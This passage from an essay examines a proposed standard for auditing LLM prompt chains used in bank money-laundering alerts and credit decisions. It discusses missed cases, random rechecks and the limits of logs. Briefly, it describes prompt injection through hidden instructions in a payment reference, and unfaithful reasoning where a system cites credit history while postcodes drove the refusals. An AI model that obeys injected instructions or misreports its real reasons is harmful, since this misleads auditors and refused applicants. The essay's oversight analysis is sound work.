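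Other errors go unnoticed. If 50 of 1,000 alerts involve real crime, the workflow might clear 800 alerts, including 10 of the criminal cases. Analysts review the remaining 200 and can correct the false alarms, but the 10 missed cases look like all the other cleared ones. If the bank rechecks a random 80 of the 800, it will find one missed case on average, and it has about a one in three chance of finding none. Hsu's method helps once someone knows that something went wrong, but in money laundering the bank often never finds out. The customer can't help either, because US law forbids a bank from telling customers that it has filed a suspicious activity report about them.

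Hsu acknowledges that reasoning traces can be unfaithful, that chains of prompts can become brittle at scale, and that logs of systems with several agents may be incomplete. The prompts are also vulnerable to injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a payment reference. A complete record would at least preserve the hidden instruction, so investigators could find it later. Prompt 9 offers less protection than it seems to, because a model that misread the transaction in prompt 2 may approve a narrative that repeats the mistake. Ordinary code that compares amounts and dates with the payment record would be a better check.

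For money-laundering alerts, Hsu's standard is mostly adequate if the bank adds experiments and random rechecks. An analyst deciding whether to investigate can verify the deposits, the linked accounts and the sanctions match without knowing what affected the score. US supervisors have not made his proposal a supervisory expectation, although the OCC's framework mentions real-time observability as a possible part of monitoring.

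Credit refusals are different because the lender owes the applicant the actual reasons. If the lender discovers that its system has been citing credit history when postcodes caused the refusals, it can fix the prompt for future applicants. But the people it has already refused still have notices that give a false reason, and some may be waiting to build a longer credit history before they reapply.
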